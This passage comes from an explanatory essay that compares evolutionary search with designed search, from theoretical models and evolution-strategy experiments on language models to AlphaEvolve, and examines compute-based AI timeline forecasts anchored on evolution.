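| Only whether the whole string is correct | up to 10^30 | about 10^30 | up to 10^30 |

Foresight can still help with the all-or-nothing test if it includes more than a better search method. An engineer who already knows 60 of the bits has 2^40 (about 10^12) strings left to try. An engineer who can replace the test with a count of correct bits needs only 101 guesses. The saving depends on the problem and on what the engineer knows about it, so no fixed multiplier converts evolution's effort into an engineer's.

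These figures measure the number of guesses, not the amount of computation. Doerr points out that this kind of analysis sets no limit on the time a method takes to choose its next guess, so some problems that are very hard to compute need surprisingly few guesses. A designer who needs fewer trials may lose part of that saving to the time spent working out what to try. This may not matter much for minds, since testing each candidate would probably take most of the computation anyway.

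### Why no search is best at everything

David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1997, shows that all search methods that never repeat a candidate do equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates. This may seem to rule out any general advantage for designers.

If three candidates, A, B and C, each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. Trying A and then B finds a score of 1 in six of the eight sets. Trying A and then C also succeeds in six, and no rule for choosing the second candidate does better. If all sets are equally likely, the scores seen so far provide no information about the others.

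That assumption is very unrealistic. Nearly all possible ways of scoring 100-bit strings give unrelated scores to the roughly 10^30 strings, and natural selection would do as badly on them as any other search method. In nature, though, animals with similar bodies usually survive and reproduce about equally well. The theorem implies that a designer's advantage must come from a good match between the method and the problem. It doesn't establish how well engineers can match their methods to the problem of producing intelligence, or how well evolution's method matched it.

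Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. That many blind guesses would be expected to find a hidden string of only about 100 to 133 bits. The human genome has about 6 × 10^9 bits, so unless hardly any of them matter, selection must have favored partial solutions for most of the way. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10^1000, luck might account for another 3,300 bits or so. This is tiny compared with a genome, but it could include a crucial step whose partial versions gave no advantage.

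Baum's estimate also suggests that a search could need far fewer trials than evolution did. Dividing the number of creatures by the number of bits in the genome gives roughly 10^20 to 10^30 lives per bit, whereas the searcher who tests bits one at a time uses about one guess per bit. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude in *trials* is therefore not absurd. But most of those creatures belonged to lineages that did not lead to humans, and nobody has a test for minds as informative as the one this searcher uses. Each trial of a nearly human candidate would also take far more computation than simulating a worm.

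### Mutations that are programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin compared blind, cumulative and intelligent search in a model whose organisms are computer programs. In one version, an organism's fitness is the size of the number it computes. The busy beaver function, BB(N), is the largest number that a program of N bits can compute, and it grows faster than any computable function. Chaitin chose this target because, as *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) puts it, reaching it "requires maximal creativity".

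*On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) summarises Chaitin's results. Exhaustive search takes about 2^N mutations. An intelligent search that knows the structure of the target and picks the best order of mutations takes about N. Cumulative search, in which random mutations build on earlier successes, takes between N^2 and N^3. Ignoring constant factors, for N = 100 this is about 10^30 mutations for exhaustive search, 100 for intelligent search, and 10,000 to a million for cumulative search. Cumulative search therefore takes 100 to 10,000 times as many mutations as intelligent search at this N, and the ratio increases as N grows.

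The result depends heavily on what counts as a mutation. In Chaitin's model, a mutation is a program that takes the whole organism as input and outputs the next one, so a single mutation can rewrite everything. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) quotes Chaitin's conclusion that with random point mutations, which change individual bits, evolution takes time exponential in N, as exhaustive search does. Real mutations can copy or delete long stretches of DNA, but they aren't arbitrary programs.

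A second assumption, that an organism may run for an unlimited time, matters less than it seems. It means no real computer could carry out the original model, but *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) describes a later proof by Abrahão for programs with a time limit, in which reaching n bits of complexity takes on the order of n^2 × (log n)^2 mutations.

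The model doesn't include brains or bodies, and its organisms can always find a larger number, so its figures don't apply to the evolution of intelligence. But it shows that the same selection can be fast or hopeless depending on which changes mutation tends to make. This somewhat supports Baum's view that the organisation of the genome was itself valuable.

### How much a generation can gain

Shulman and Bostrom point to the physicist David MacKay, who calculated upper limits on how much information selection can add to a genome in each generation. In his model fitness is additive, meaning that each good bit adds the same amount whatever the others are. Fitness is again the count of correct bits, but here a whole population is searching.

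MacKay's population gains at most about one bit per generation through mutation alone, but it can gain on the order of √G bits with sex, where G is the number of bits in the genome. Sex helps because two good mutations that arise in different animals can end up in the same descendant. Without sex, the two lineages compete, and one of the mutations is usually lost. For a genome of 10^8 bits, √G is 10^4, so a population with sex would need roughly 10^4 generations to get the whole genome right, compared with 10^8 for one without.

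The implications for the human brain depend heavily on which limit applies. Our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about six million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) since then. Those bits would have to account for whatever makes human brains special and for every other change to our bodies. At 10,000 bits per generation, the maximum would be 2.4 × 10^9 bits, which is more than the example genome can hold, so the limit would not constrain what selection could have added.

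The higher figure depends on additivity, but genes often interact, so a variant that helps one animal may harm another. *The “New Synthesis”* explains that arbitrary interactions make selection less efficient because they randomise the average effect of each variant, although some systematic kinds of interaction can make it more efficient. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit on the information gained per generation. They find that selection uses differences in fitness most efficiently when it acts weakly on each place in the genome, which fits the many traits that depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. The additive model may therefore be reasonable for a change like a gradual increase in brain size, but it seems much less suitable for one that required several new parts to work together.

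Even the lower limit wouldn't show that the human additions were easy to find, because a string of 240,000 bits is practically impossible to guess without feedback on partly correct guesses. These limits also don't apply to an engineer. They exist because animals have a limited number of offspring and selection acts only through how many survive and breed, whereas an engineer can measure many other things about each candidate.

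### What selection can't evolve

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asks which behaviours can evolve in a realistic number of generations with a realistic population. In his model, each of n conditions is either present or absent, and each combination has a best response. For example, whether a cell should make one protein might depend on which others are present. An organism gains a point for each correct response and loses one for each mistake, and its performance is its average score.

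In each generation, a limited number of mutants face a sample of situations. If any do noticeably better than the current design, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the next design is one that does about equally well. Valiant calls a class of behaviours evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point and the resources it needs grow only as a power of n, not exponentially.

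The crucial assumption is that selection depends only on an organism's overall performance, not on which situations it got wrong. Valiant assumes this because the relationship between genes and behaviour may be extremely complicated, and evolution operates without a model of it.

He proves that behaviours of the form "respond only if all of these conditions are present" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. The number of generations grows only slightly faster than n, the number of conditions. However, the number of situations his proof uses to test each mutant grows as (n ÷ ε)^6, where ε is the permitted shortfall in performance. For 100 conditions and a shortfall of 0.1, each mutant would be tested in on the order of 10^18 situations. Far fewer might be enough in practice, but a behaviour can be evolvable in this sense without evolving quickly.

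Parity functions aren't evolvable. An example is a lamp connected to 100 switches, some of which do nothing. The lamp is on when an odd number of the working switches are up, and the task is to predict when it is on. If you are wrong about whether even one switch works, your predictions are right exactly half the time, which is no better than if you are wrong about fifty. As with the all-or-nothing string, a partly correct guess has no advantage for selection to act on.

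Someone who can see individual cases can solve the problem easily. If the lamp is off when only switch 2 is up, but on when switch 1 is up too, then switch 1 works and switch 2 doesn't. Each case gives an equation, and slightly more than 100 random cases are usually enough to work out every switch by ordinary algebra, in about a million steps. A better method was useless for the all-or-nothing string because the searcher could see only the score, but here the designer can look at the cases behind it. However, one wrongly recorded case can spoil every equation combined with it.

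*Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) reports Vitaly Feldman's 2008 proof that Valiant's model is equivalent to a restricted form of learning. The learner never sees an example and can only propose a function and find out how closely its answers correlate with the right ones. Feldman also proved a result about linear separators, which add up weighted inputs and respond if the total passes a threshold, like a very simple artificial neuron. They can't evolve to be even slightly better than chance if the process has to work regardless of how common each situation is. Valiant notes that designed algorithms can learn linear separators under those same conditions, so the gap between evolution and designed algorithms isn't confined to puzzles about switches.

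These theorems don't imply that brains couldn't evolve. Valiant thinks parity functions look biologically unnatural, as his theory predicts. He also limits the theorems to a single stage of evolution with a single ideal behaviour. Over many stages, simple behaviours can become inputs to more complicated ones, and structures of any complexity can evolve as long as each layer is useful by itself. The theorems don't show whether every layer of the brain was useful by itself, which is a question for biology.

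Learning during an animal's life is another way around the limits. An animal can remember the particular berry that made it ill, so its brain can learn from individual events as well as overall scores. Evolution only had to produce a brain that learns this way, not each thing that such a brain can learn.

The gap also doesn't give today's AI methods a clear advantage over evolution. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* explains that neural networks trained by the usual methods fail to learn parity too. The designer succeeds with the switches because they know it is an algebra problem.

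### Random changes and gradients

Engineers train most neural networks by gradient descent, which has a different advantage over mutation. The gradient is a list of how much the score would change if each of the network's d adjustable parameters changed slightly. Gradient descent uses this list to adjust all the parameters at once in the direction that improves the score fastest. A technique called backpropagation produces the whole list with about as much computation as a few tests of the network, however large d is.

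A mutation changes the parameters in a random direction. When there are many parameters, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. If the score changes smoothly and curves equally in all directions, a random direction achieves on average only 1/d of the improvement that a gradient step does, even with the best step size, where d is the number of parameters. Mutation therefore needs about d tests to match one gradient step. That is about nine orders of magnitude more tests than gradient steps with a billion parameters and about twelve with a trillion, both within Shulman and Bostrom's range.

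The penalty can be much smaller than d, because it depends on how many combinations of parameters affect the score. If only a thousand do, mutations can be larger without doing harm, and the penalty is closer to a thousand.

For the brain, d in this calculation should be the number of parameters in the rules by which brains grow and learn, because evolution was searching for those rules. That number is at most the size of the genome, 6 × 10^9 bits, and may be far smaller. Setting d to 10^14, Legg's figure for the number of synapses, would be a mistake, because a genome of this size can't specify the strength of each synapse separately. Most of these strengths must come from growth and learning.

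Gradient descent also requires a score that changes smoothly with the parameters, and a way to calculate how each parameter affects it. Engineers have both when they train a network to predict the next word of a text, but not when the score is whether an animal survives and breeds, or when the choice is discrete, such as adding a new kind of component or changing the learning rule. For discrete choices, engineers also have to use trial and error, and they save trials only to the extent that their proposals are better than random changes.

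## Experiments comparing evolutionary search with designed search

Theorems can establish exactly how much search is needed only for toy problems. Experiments with working programs can show how much foresight reduces the search in practice, and whether the reduction comes from better tests, a better starting point or better variations. The programs range from digital organisms that mutate blindly to systems in which a language model, trained on human writing, proposes every change.

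### Rewards for simpler steps

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, bred programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. Each population had 3,600 of these digital organisms. Their common ancestor had 50 instructions. It needed 15 to copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Organisms that could perform any of nine logic operations on strings of bits got more processor time, so they reproduced faster.

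The hardest operation, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Only one of the 26 available instructions, "nand", performs any logic. It outputs a 0 if both its inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. An organism that got even one of the 32 bits wrong received no reward.

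Performing a one-nand operation doubled an organism's processor time. Each additional nand that an operation needed doubled the reward again, so EQU, which needs five, multiplied processor time by 32. The researchers then removed some or all of the rewards for simpler operations and kept everything else the same.

| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
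| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they produced more genomes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when all nine operations were rewarded. These numbers imply that rewarding simpler operations made each new genome at least ten times as likely to lead to EQU. The true factor could be far larger, since nobody knows how long the failed populations would have needed.

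Mutation was blind in every row, so the difference measures how much well-chosen tests help. Partial credit gave the same advantage in the problem with the stones.

The rewards didn't have to lead along one particular route to EQU. Each of the eight simpler operations was missing from the parent of the first EQU organism in at least one of the 23 successful populations. The researchers traced one population step by step and found that EQU appeared after 111 genetic changes. The change just before it had destroyed a simpler operation and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so a designer who required every step to be an improvement would have blocked this route.

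Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that could be built from useful simpler ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions. That is a good answer for biology, but an engineer still has to find the simpler steps. For EQU this was easy, because the researchers could work out how many nands each operation needs. Nobody has a comparable list of steps towards general intelligence, although Legg's proposal to start with trivial pattern-recognition tasks is an attempt at one.

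A designer may not have to write the whole list. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a later study of digital organisms, reports that coevolution can supply part of it. When organisms evolve in response to one another, each can face a harder test as its rivals improve.

### Evolution strategies against gradients

An evolution strategy adjusts the parameters of a neural network whose structure a designer has fixed. At each step, the program makes several copies of the network, adds a small random change to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network towards the changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below, and discards the copies. The designer also supplies the rule for combining the scores, but the program never calculates a gradient.

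In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans and colleagues (2017) compared an evolution strategy with TRPO, a gradient-based form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good outcomes. The results varied widely by task. The evolution strategy took 1.4 million steps to reach TRPO's final score at controlling a simulated swimmer, while TRPO took 4.6 million. On another task, the evolution strategy needed 38 million steps to reach TRPO's final score and TRPO needed 4.8 million.

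Networks trained this way had at most a few million parameters, and most researchers doubted that the method would work for language models, which have billions. The doubt was reasonable, since matching one gradient step with random changes can take about as many tests as the model has parameters.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, nevertheless tuned language models of up to eight billion parameters with only 30 copies per step, whereas earlier work had used a thousand or more for much smaller networks. They compared their method with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods for language models, on Countdown, a task in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the best result from either PPO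 or GRPO in the third column.

| Model | Before tuning | PPO or GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

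All the methods evaluated the same number of answers to training problems. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model, but used the same settings for every run of the evolution strategy.

The advantage may be smaller than it looks in the table. *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2026) reports that reruns with the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 28 to 31%, depending on the software, rather than 37%. That is still about twice the figure for PPO and GRPO, though their results might change in a rerun too. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds about the same accuracy from evolution strategies and GRPO. It seems safe to say that evolution strategies are competitive with GRPO on tasks like this one, which is surprising even if they have no advantage.

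Part of the explanation is that PPO and GRPO don't have an exact gradient of the score either. An answer to a Countdown problem is scored right or wrong, and backpropagation can't differentiate that score. Both methods have to sample many answers and use the results to estimate how to adjust the model, so evolution strategies are at less of a disadvantage here than they would be in next-word prediction.

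Averaging is another part. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) tracked how the 30 copies compared with their parent during training on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. After an early phase, almost every copy was worse than the parent, yet the parent kept improving. A search that replaced the parent only with a better copy would have stopped improving at that point.

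This can happen because random changes to billions of parameters all have almost the same overall size. A change of that size does about the same damage in any direction, so the remaining differences between scores indicate which directions are better. The program then takes a much smaller step in the averaged direction. Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the parent, but training made much less progress. Following only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down, also worked less well than averaging. The method is named after evolution, but unlike natural selection, it can make progress without any copy being better than its parent.

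Dailey and colleagues also analyse a simplified case in which the score changes linearly. With d parameters and N copies, the sideways part of each update is about √(d ÷ N) times as large as the useful part. For seven billion parameters and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times as large. The update helps only if most of this sideways movement is harmless. There is some evidence that few directions matter much when researchers fine-tune a pretrained language model.

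*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model trained with an evolution strategy gradually loses skills it had before, and that its parameters drift about a thousand times further than under GRPO for the same number of updates. In an earlier experiment, however, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers and found that their evolution strategy kept its behaviour closer to the original model's, while GRPO sometimes made it produce short strings of nonsense. Whether a model keeps its old skills may depend on the task and the length of training.

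### How much the starting point contributes

Every model in the Countdown table had already gone through pretraining, in which gradient descent trains a network to predict huge amounts of text. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, show how much pretraining contributes. They made thousands of randomly changed copies of a pretrained model, kept the 50 that did best on some training problems, and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. This search used no gradients and no further rounds of mutation.

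This guessing did about as well as PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies for the same amount of training computation, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and chemistry. The comparison somewhat favors guessing, because it requires 50 models to answer each question, and the other methods also improve when answers are combined by voting. Some of the gain is also superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points because the modified versions put answers in the required format, and by another 12 points because they solved problems that the original had got wrong.

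Without pretraining, the same procedure scored close to zero at every model size. It also failed on a very small pretrained model. Good solutions were common only near large models that gradient descent had already trained. The success of evolution strategies with 30 copies is therefore poor evidence that mutation could have produced those models.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a language model from scratch by mutation. Their method, EGGROLL, represents the random changes more efficiently, which let them use populations of up to 1,048,576. Their small, six-layer network learned to predict text one character at a time. Its final error was 3.40 bits per character, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar dimensions trained by a basic form of gradient descent on the same amount of data per step.

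The largest evolutionary run took about 180 times as many processor hours as the gradient-based one. The two networks also had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The ratio of actual computation was probably higher than 180, because training a single small network on a few sequences at a time leaves much of a modern chip idle, while testing a million variants keeps it busy.

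Mutation may also become less efficient as models grow. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates that the variance of the estimated update grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in a layer. Sarkar and colleagues have shown that mutation can train a language model from scratch, but the computation required would be prohibitive for a large model unless the method improved a great deal.

### Who designs the learning algorithm

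In all these experiments, people wrote the rules by which the network learns, whereas natural selection also had to produce the brain's learning rules. A few projects have tried to automate the search for learning rules. AutoML-Zero, which Google researchers published in 2020, evolved programs from basic mathematical operations and arrived at small neural networks trained by gradient descent. Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021) searched for loss functions, the formulas that measure how wrong a reinforcement learning program's predictions are. One of their searches found temporal-difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction by comparing it with a later one.

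Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues that such searches will not be the main designers of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He breaks the analogy with evolution into three claims:

- An automated outer process searches for an inner algorithm, as evolution searched for the brain.
- The outer process does most of the real design work, and people don't understand how the result works.
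- The inner algorithm is the intelligent system, and can go on learning without help from the outer process.

Byrnes thinks AGI could plausibly fit two of these claims but is unlikely to fit all three. He prefers instead to compare the genome to source code, learning during a lifetime to training, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. Engineers write the source code, so they take evolution's place.

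He points out that people who built flapping machines studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of candidate bodies. He also thinks automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as a program that recognises objects in photographs. Learning algorithms are the opposite, since their principles are fairly simple but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks.

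His strongest argument is that slow trials limit what the outer search can find. If each candidate has to learn about the world from scratch before anyone can tell how good it is, and this takes weeks or months, the search gets only dozens of bits of information on any timescale that engineers would accept. That may be enough to choose a learning rate or the number of layers, but not to invent a learning algorithm. Programmers would do better to look at each result, work out what went wrong and change the code themselves.

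Even a successful search might produce a slow algorithm. If a network needs a sorting procedure that nobody planned for, it has to imitate one by multiplying matrices, although the chip could sort the numbers directly. Byrnes expects this to make the algorithm slower than a human-designed equivalent, possibly by orders of magnitude.

Readers objected in the discussion below Byrnes's essay, and one asked why Co-Reyes's result wasn't a case of evolutionary search inventing temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the search chose at most 104 bits of the final program, about as many as in a hidden string of 100 bits, and that people had written thousands of lines of code around them. The researchers had also deliberately made their search space large enough to include known methods. This reply is convincing for Co-Reyes's result but less so for AutoML-Zero, which started with much less.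 Byrnes also answered more generally that, as far as he knows, searches of this kind haven't produced the best available learning algorithms.

Another reader pointed out that machine learning already relies on automated search more than aircraft design ever did, and that trained models have improved greatly with little change to the algorithms that train them. Byrnes agreed that precedents from other fields are of limited use, but thought that human inventions such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, had also mattered a great deal.

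The most serious objection is that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, using a procedure that gradient descent found and no programmer wrote. Byrnes accepts that this is learning of a sort, but doubts that it could lead to AGI unless the model's parameters also kept changing, partly because GPT-3 could take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Later models can take in far more, which weakens that reply. GPT-3's ability to learn this way shows that an automated search can find a learning algorithm nobody designed. But that search used gradients and human writing, so we can infer little from it about how much computation mutation and selection would need to find one.

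One objector also expected the loss of speed to be well under a factor of ten, because designers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the chip. The objector thought progress in automating the design of learning algorithms was slow, and therefore expected a fully automated route to take about 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. Both guesses are at least eight orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41.

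If Byrnes is right, human-level AI could still be feasible soon, but the computation that evolution used would be a poor guide to what it would take to develop it. People would do the hardest part of the search by thinking, which estimates based on worms or sunlight don't include.

More recent work uses language models to write the candidate designs. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested automated searches for scaffolds, which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer one question. Every scaffold found by the usual search procedures did worse on new questions from a mathematics contest than a simple human design that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

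The searches had scored each scaffold on only about a hundred questions, so they often picked one that had done well by luck. Retesting the most promising candidates more thoroughly produced a scaffold about as good as a vote among ten answers. This fits Byrnes's point about expensive trials, since an automated search gains little information from each test when tests are expensive and unreliable.

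### Language models that propose the changes

Ordinary genetic programming makes blind changes to programs, and most of these changes do nothing or break something. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* in 2024, has a language model rewrite the programs instead. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, appeared in 2025 and keeps a population of programs. It gives some of the better ones to a language model to modify, scores the results with an evaluator, adds the best new programs to the population, and repeats the cycle (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

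The designer's knowledge guides the search in all three places where foresight can help. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer supplies the evaluator, which serves as the test, along with expert instructions and a first version of the code. The language model supplies the variations. It has learned from a vast number of existing programs which changes are sensible, so it can try a known optimisation method where a random mutation would insert a stray symbol.

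According to *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuit designs and code for multiplying matrices. Georgiev and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems. Other groups have since built open-source versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve.

These systems need few trials. ShinkaEvolve's developers ran it for 150 generations, at a cost of about $12, to find a very good way of packing 26 circles into a square. The digital organisms went through millions of genomes to evolve a single logic operation. The two problems are too different for this comparison to measure how many trials designed search saves, and Gideoni and colleagues didn't run blind mutation on the problems they gave to ShinkaEvolve. Still, random edits seem very unlikely to produce working geometry software in a few hundred attempts.

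The choice of language model matters less than one might expect. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that three models from OpenAI and Anthropic beat AlphaEvolve's published result on a circle-packing problem without changes to the rest of the system. A smaller model also beat it, but only after a longer search.

### Repeated sampling in place of evolution

If a language model's proposals are this good, the evolutionary part may contribute little. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two alternatives that don't select parents by fitness. In the simpler one, the model writes many programs independently and the researchers keep the best. In the other, the model also sees a random sample of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores.

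They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. All three methods used language models from the same family and had a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling with earlier programs did so on six. The table shows three of the problems. AlphaEvolve's figures come from its developers, who probably spent much more.

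| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling with earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality, a problem in analysis (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

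ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a few of these comparisons could change if repeated. But the pattern also appeared on ten difficult optimisation tasks. With 50 programs per method, both simple versions beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of them.

Building on earlier attempts helps with some problems. In ten machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat a purpose-built system called AIDE in only two, while sampling that built on earlier programs did so in six. A small budget may also hide the benefits of a longer or better-informed search. On the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve's 593 is far ahead of everything the $20 runs found, although its developers may also have given it more mathematical knowledge.

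Gideoni and colleagues measured the value of such knowledge directly. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles contain expert hints, such as where to place the larger circles and which optimisation software to use. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. Three runs of each kind are too few to say how large the effect is, but someone comparing two systems could easily mistake better hints for a better search.

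Reformulating a problem made a much bigger difference than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, every system lowered the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and be easier to optimise. Every system then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, a further gain about twenty times as large as the first. Georgiev and colleagues likewise found that AlphaEvolve sometimes made progress only with a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem.

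### Whose foresight it is

AlphaEvolve and its successors are the closest existing examples of the guided genetic programs that Bostrom had in mind. Their results on mathematical and programming problems support his view that guidance makes the search far more efficient. Most of the efficiency seems to come from the language model and the people who formulate the problems, and little from selection.

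This makes it difficult to turn the saving into an estimate for human-level AI. The $20 covers using a language model but not training it, and the model learned from text written by people, whose intelligence had already evolved. Dividing evolution's 10^41 FLOP by the saving that AlphaEvolve achieves would ignore what it took to produce human knowledge and treat that knowledge as available from the start.

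A forecaster can reply that engineers don't have to start from nothing. They have existing text, trained models and a century of mathematics about computation, and they will use all of it. That is a good reason to expect them to need much less computation than evolution did, but it is based on the state of engineering rather than the history of life.

The tests used in these experiments would be harder to adapt to evolving general intelligence than the methods of generating variations. A computer can quickly check whether 26 circles overlap, and can give a slightly better packing a slightly higher score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, even for well-defined scientific problems. None of these systems has had to evolve general intelligence, which would require a test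 that could detect small improvements in reasoning across almost every subject.

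## Forecast dates based on evolution, and how they have fared

To turn an amount of computation into a date, a forecaster needs a starting point and a growth rate. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is 17.5 orders of magnitude larger. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it reaches the anchor after about 31 years, in 2051. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, it gets there after about 17 years, in 2037.

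### How far an error moves the date

Other estimates of evolution's computation give other dates.

| Computation required | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years from 2020 at 3.6-fold growth | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (the evolution anchor) | 17.5 | 31 | 17 |
| 4 × 10^51 FLOP (all animals' neurons, dearest model) | 28.1 | 51 | 27 |
| The same, less 25 orders of magnitude for better search | 3.1 | 6 | 3 |
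| 10^60 FLOP (every atom) | 36.5 | 66 | 35 |

The second and third rows are based on the same neurons, simulated in the same detail over the same billion years. They differ only in a guess about how much wasted effort a clever programmer could avoid. Depending on that guess, a forecaster in 2020 could have used this neuron count to predict human-level AI in 2071 or in 2023.

Shulman and Bostrom's published range for the computing speed needed to rerun evolution covers 13 orders of magnitude. This spreads the forecast date over about 23 years at the lower growth rate and 13 years at the higher. Their uncertainty about search efficiency, up to 25 orders of magnitude, corresponds to a spread of up to about 45 years at the lower rate and 24 years at the higher.

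These delays are surprisingly short for such large errors, because fast growth makes almost any computing requirement look affordable within a lifetime. Astral Codex Ten, for example, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, yet that error would move the date by only four to seven years.

But the higher rate almost certainly can't last long enough. Of the 10.7-fold yearly growth, a factor of 3.6 comes from using more computation and 3.0 from better algorithms. Over 17 years, the growth in computation would make the largest training runs about three billion times larger. If chips halved in price every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, they would provide a factor of about a hundred, and bigger budgets and longer runs would have to provide the remaining factor of about 26 million. If runs got no longer, the largest one in 2037 would cost about $26 trillion,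 up from the $1 million that Cotra assumed for the largest projects of 2020. That is more than the entire US economy produced in 2020.

### Cotra's weights and ceilings

Cotra's forecast avoids such budgets because it puts a ceiling on every kind of growth. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists them:

- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to 1% of US GDP.
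- The price of computation falls by a factor of a million over fifty years and then stops falling.
- Better algorithms can reduce the requirement for the evolution anchor by a factor of at most 100,000.

Together, these ceilings allow computation to grow by about 17 orders of magnitude, almost exactly the gap between the largest runs of 2020 and the anchor. Nearly all of that growth has happened by the 2070s, and after that the computation available grows only as fast as the economy. On this anchor alone, the probability in Cotra's forecast therefore reaches 50% only around 2090 and is still about 50% in 2100. The ceilings also make 2051 too early under her assumptions, which imply growth of about 13 orders of magnitude over the first thirty years, an average of 2.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold.

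The 2090 date depends heavily on the assumed limit to algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved threefold a year without limit, while spending and chip prices stayed within Cotra's ceilings, the evolution anchor would become affordable around 2040, fifty years earlier, with no change to the estimate of evolution's computation. Algorithms would then have to do the same work as those of 2020 with about a three-billionth of the computation, which may be impossible.

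The evolution anchor is one of several biological comparisons that Cotra combined in her forecast, weighting each by how likely it was to be roughly right. The weights below are those Hobbhahn lists in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022).

| Comparison | Typical requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in one human lifetime | 10^27 | 5% |
| Training a network as powerful as a brain (three versions) | 10^32 to 10^37 | 65% |
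| The same, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

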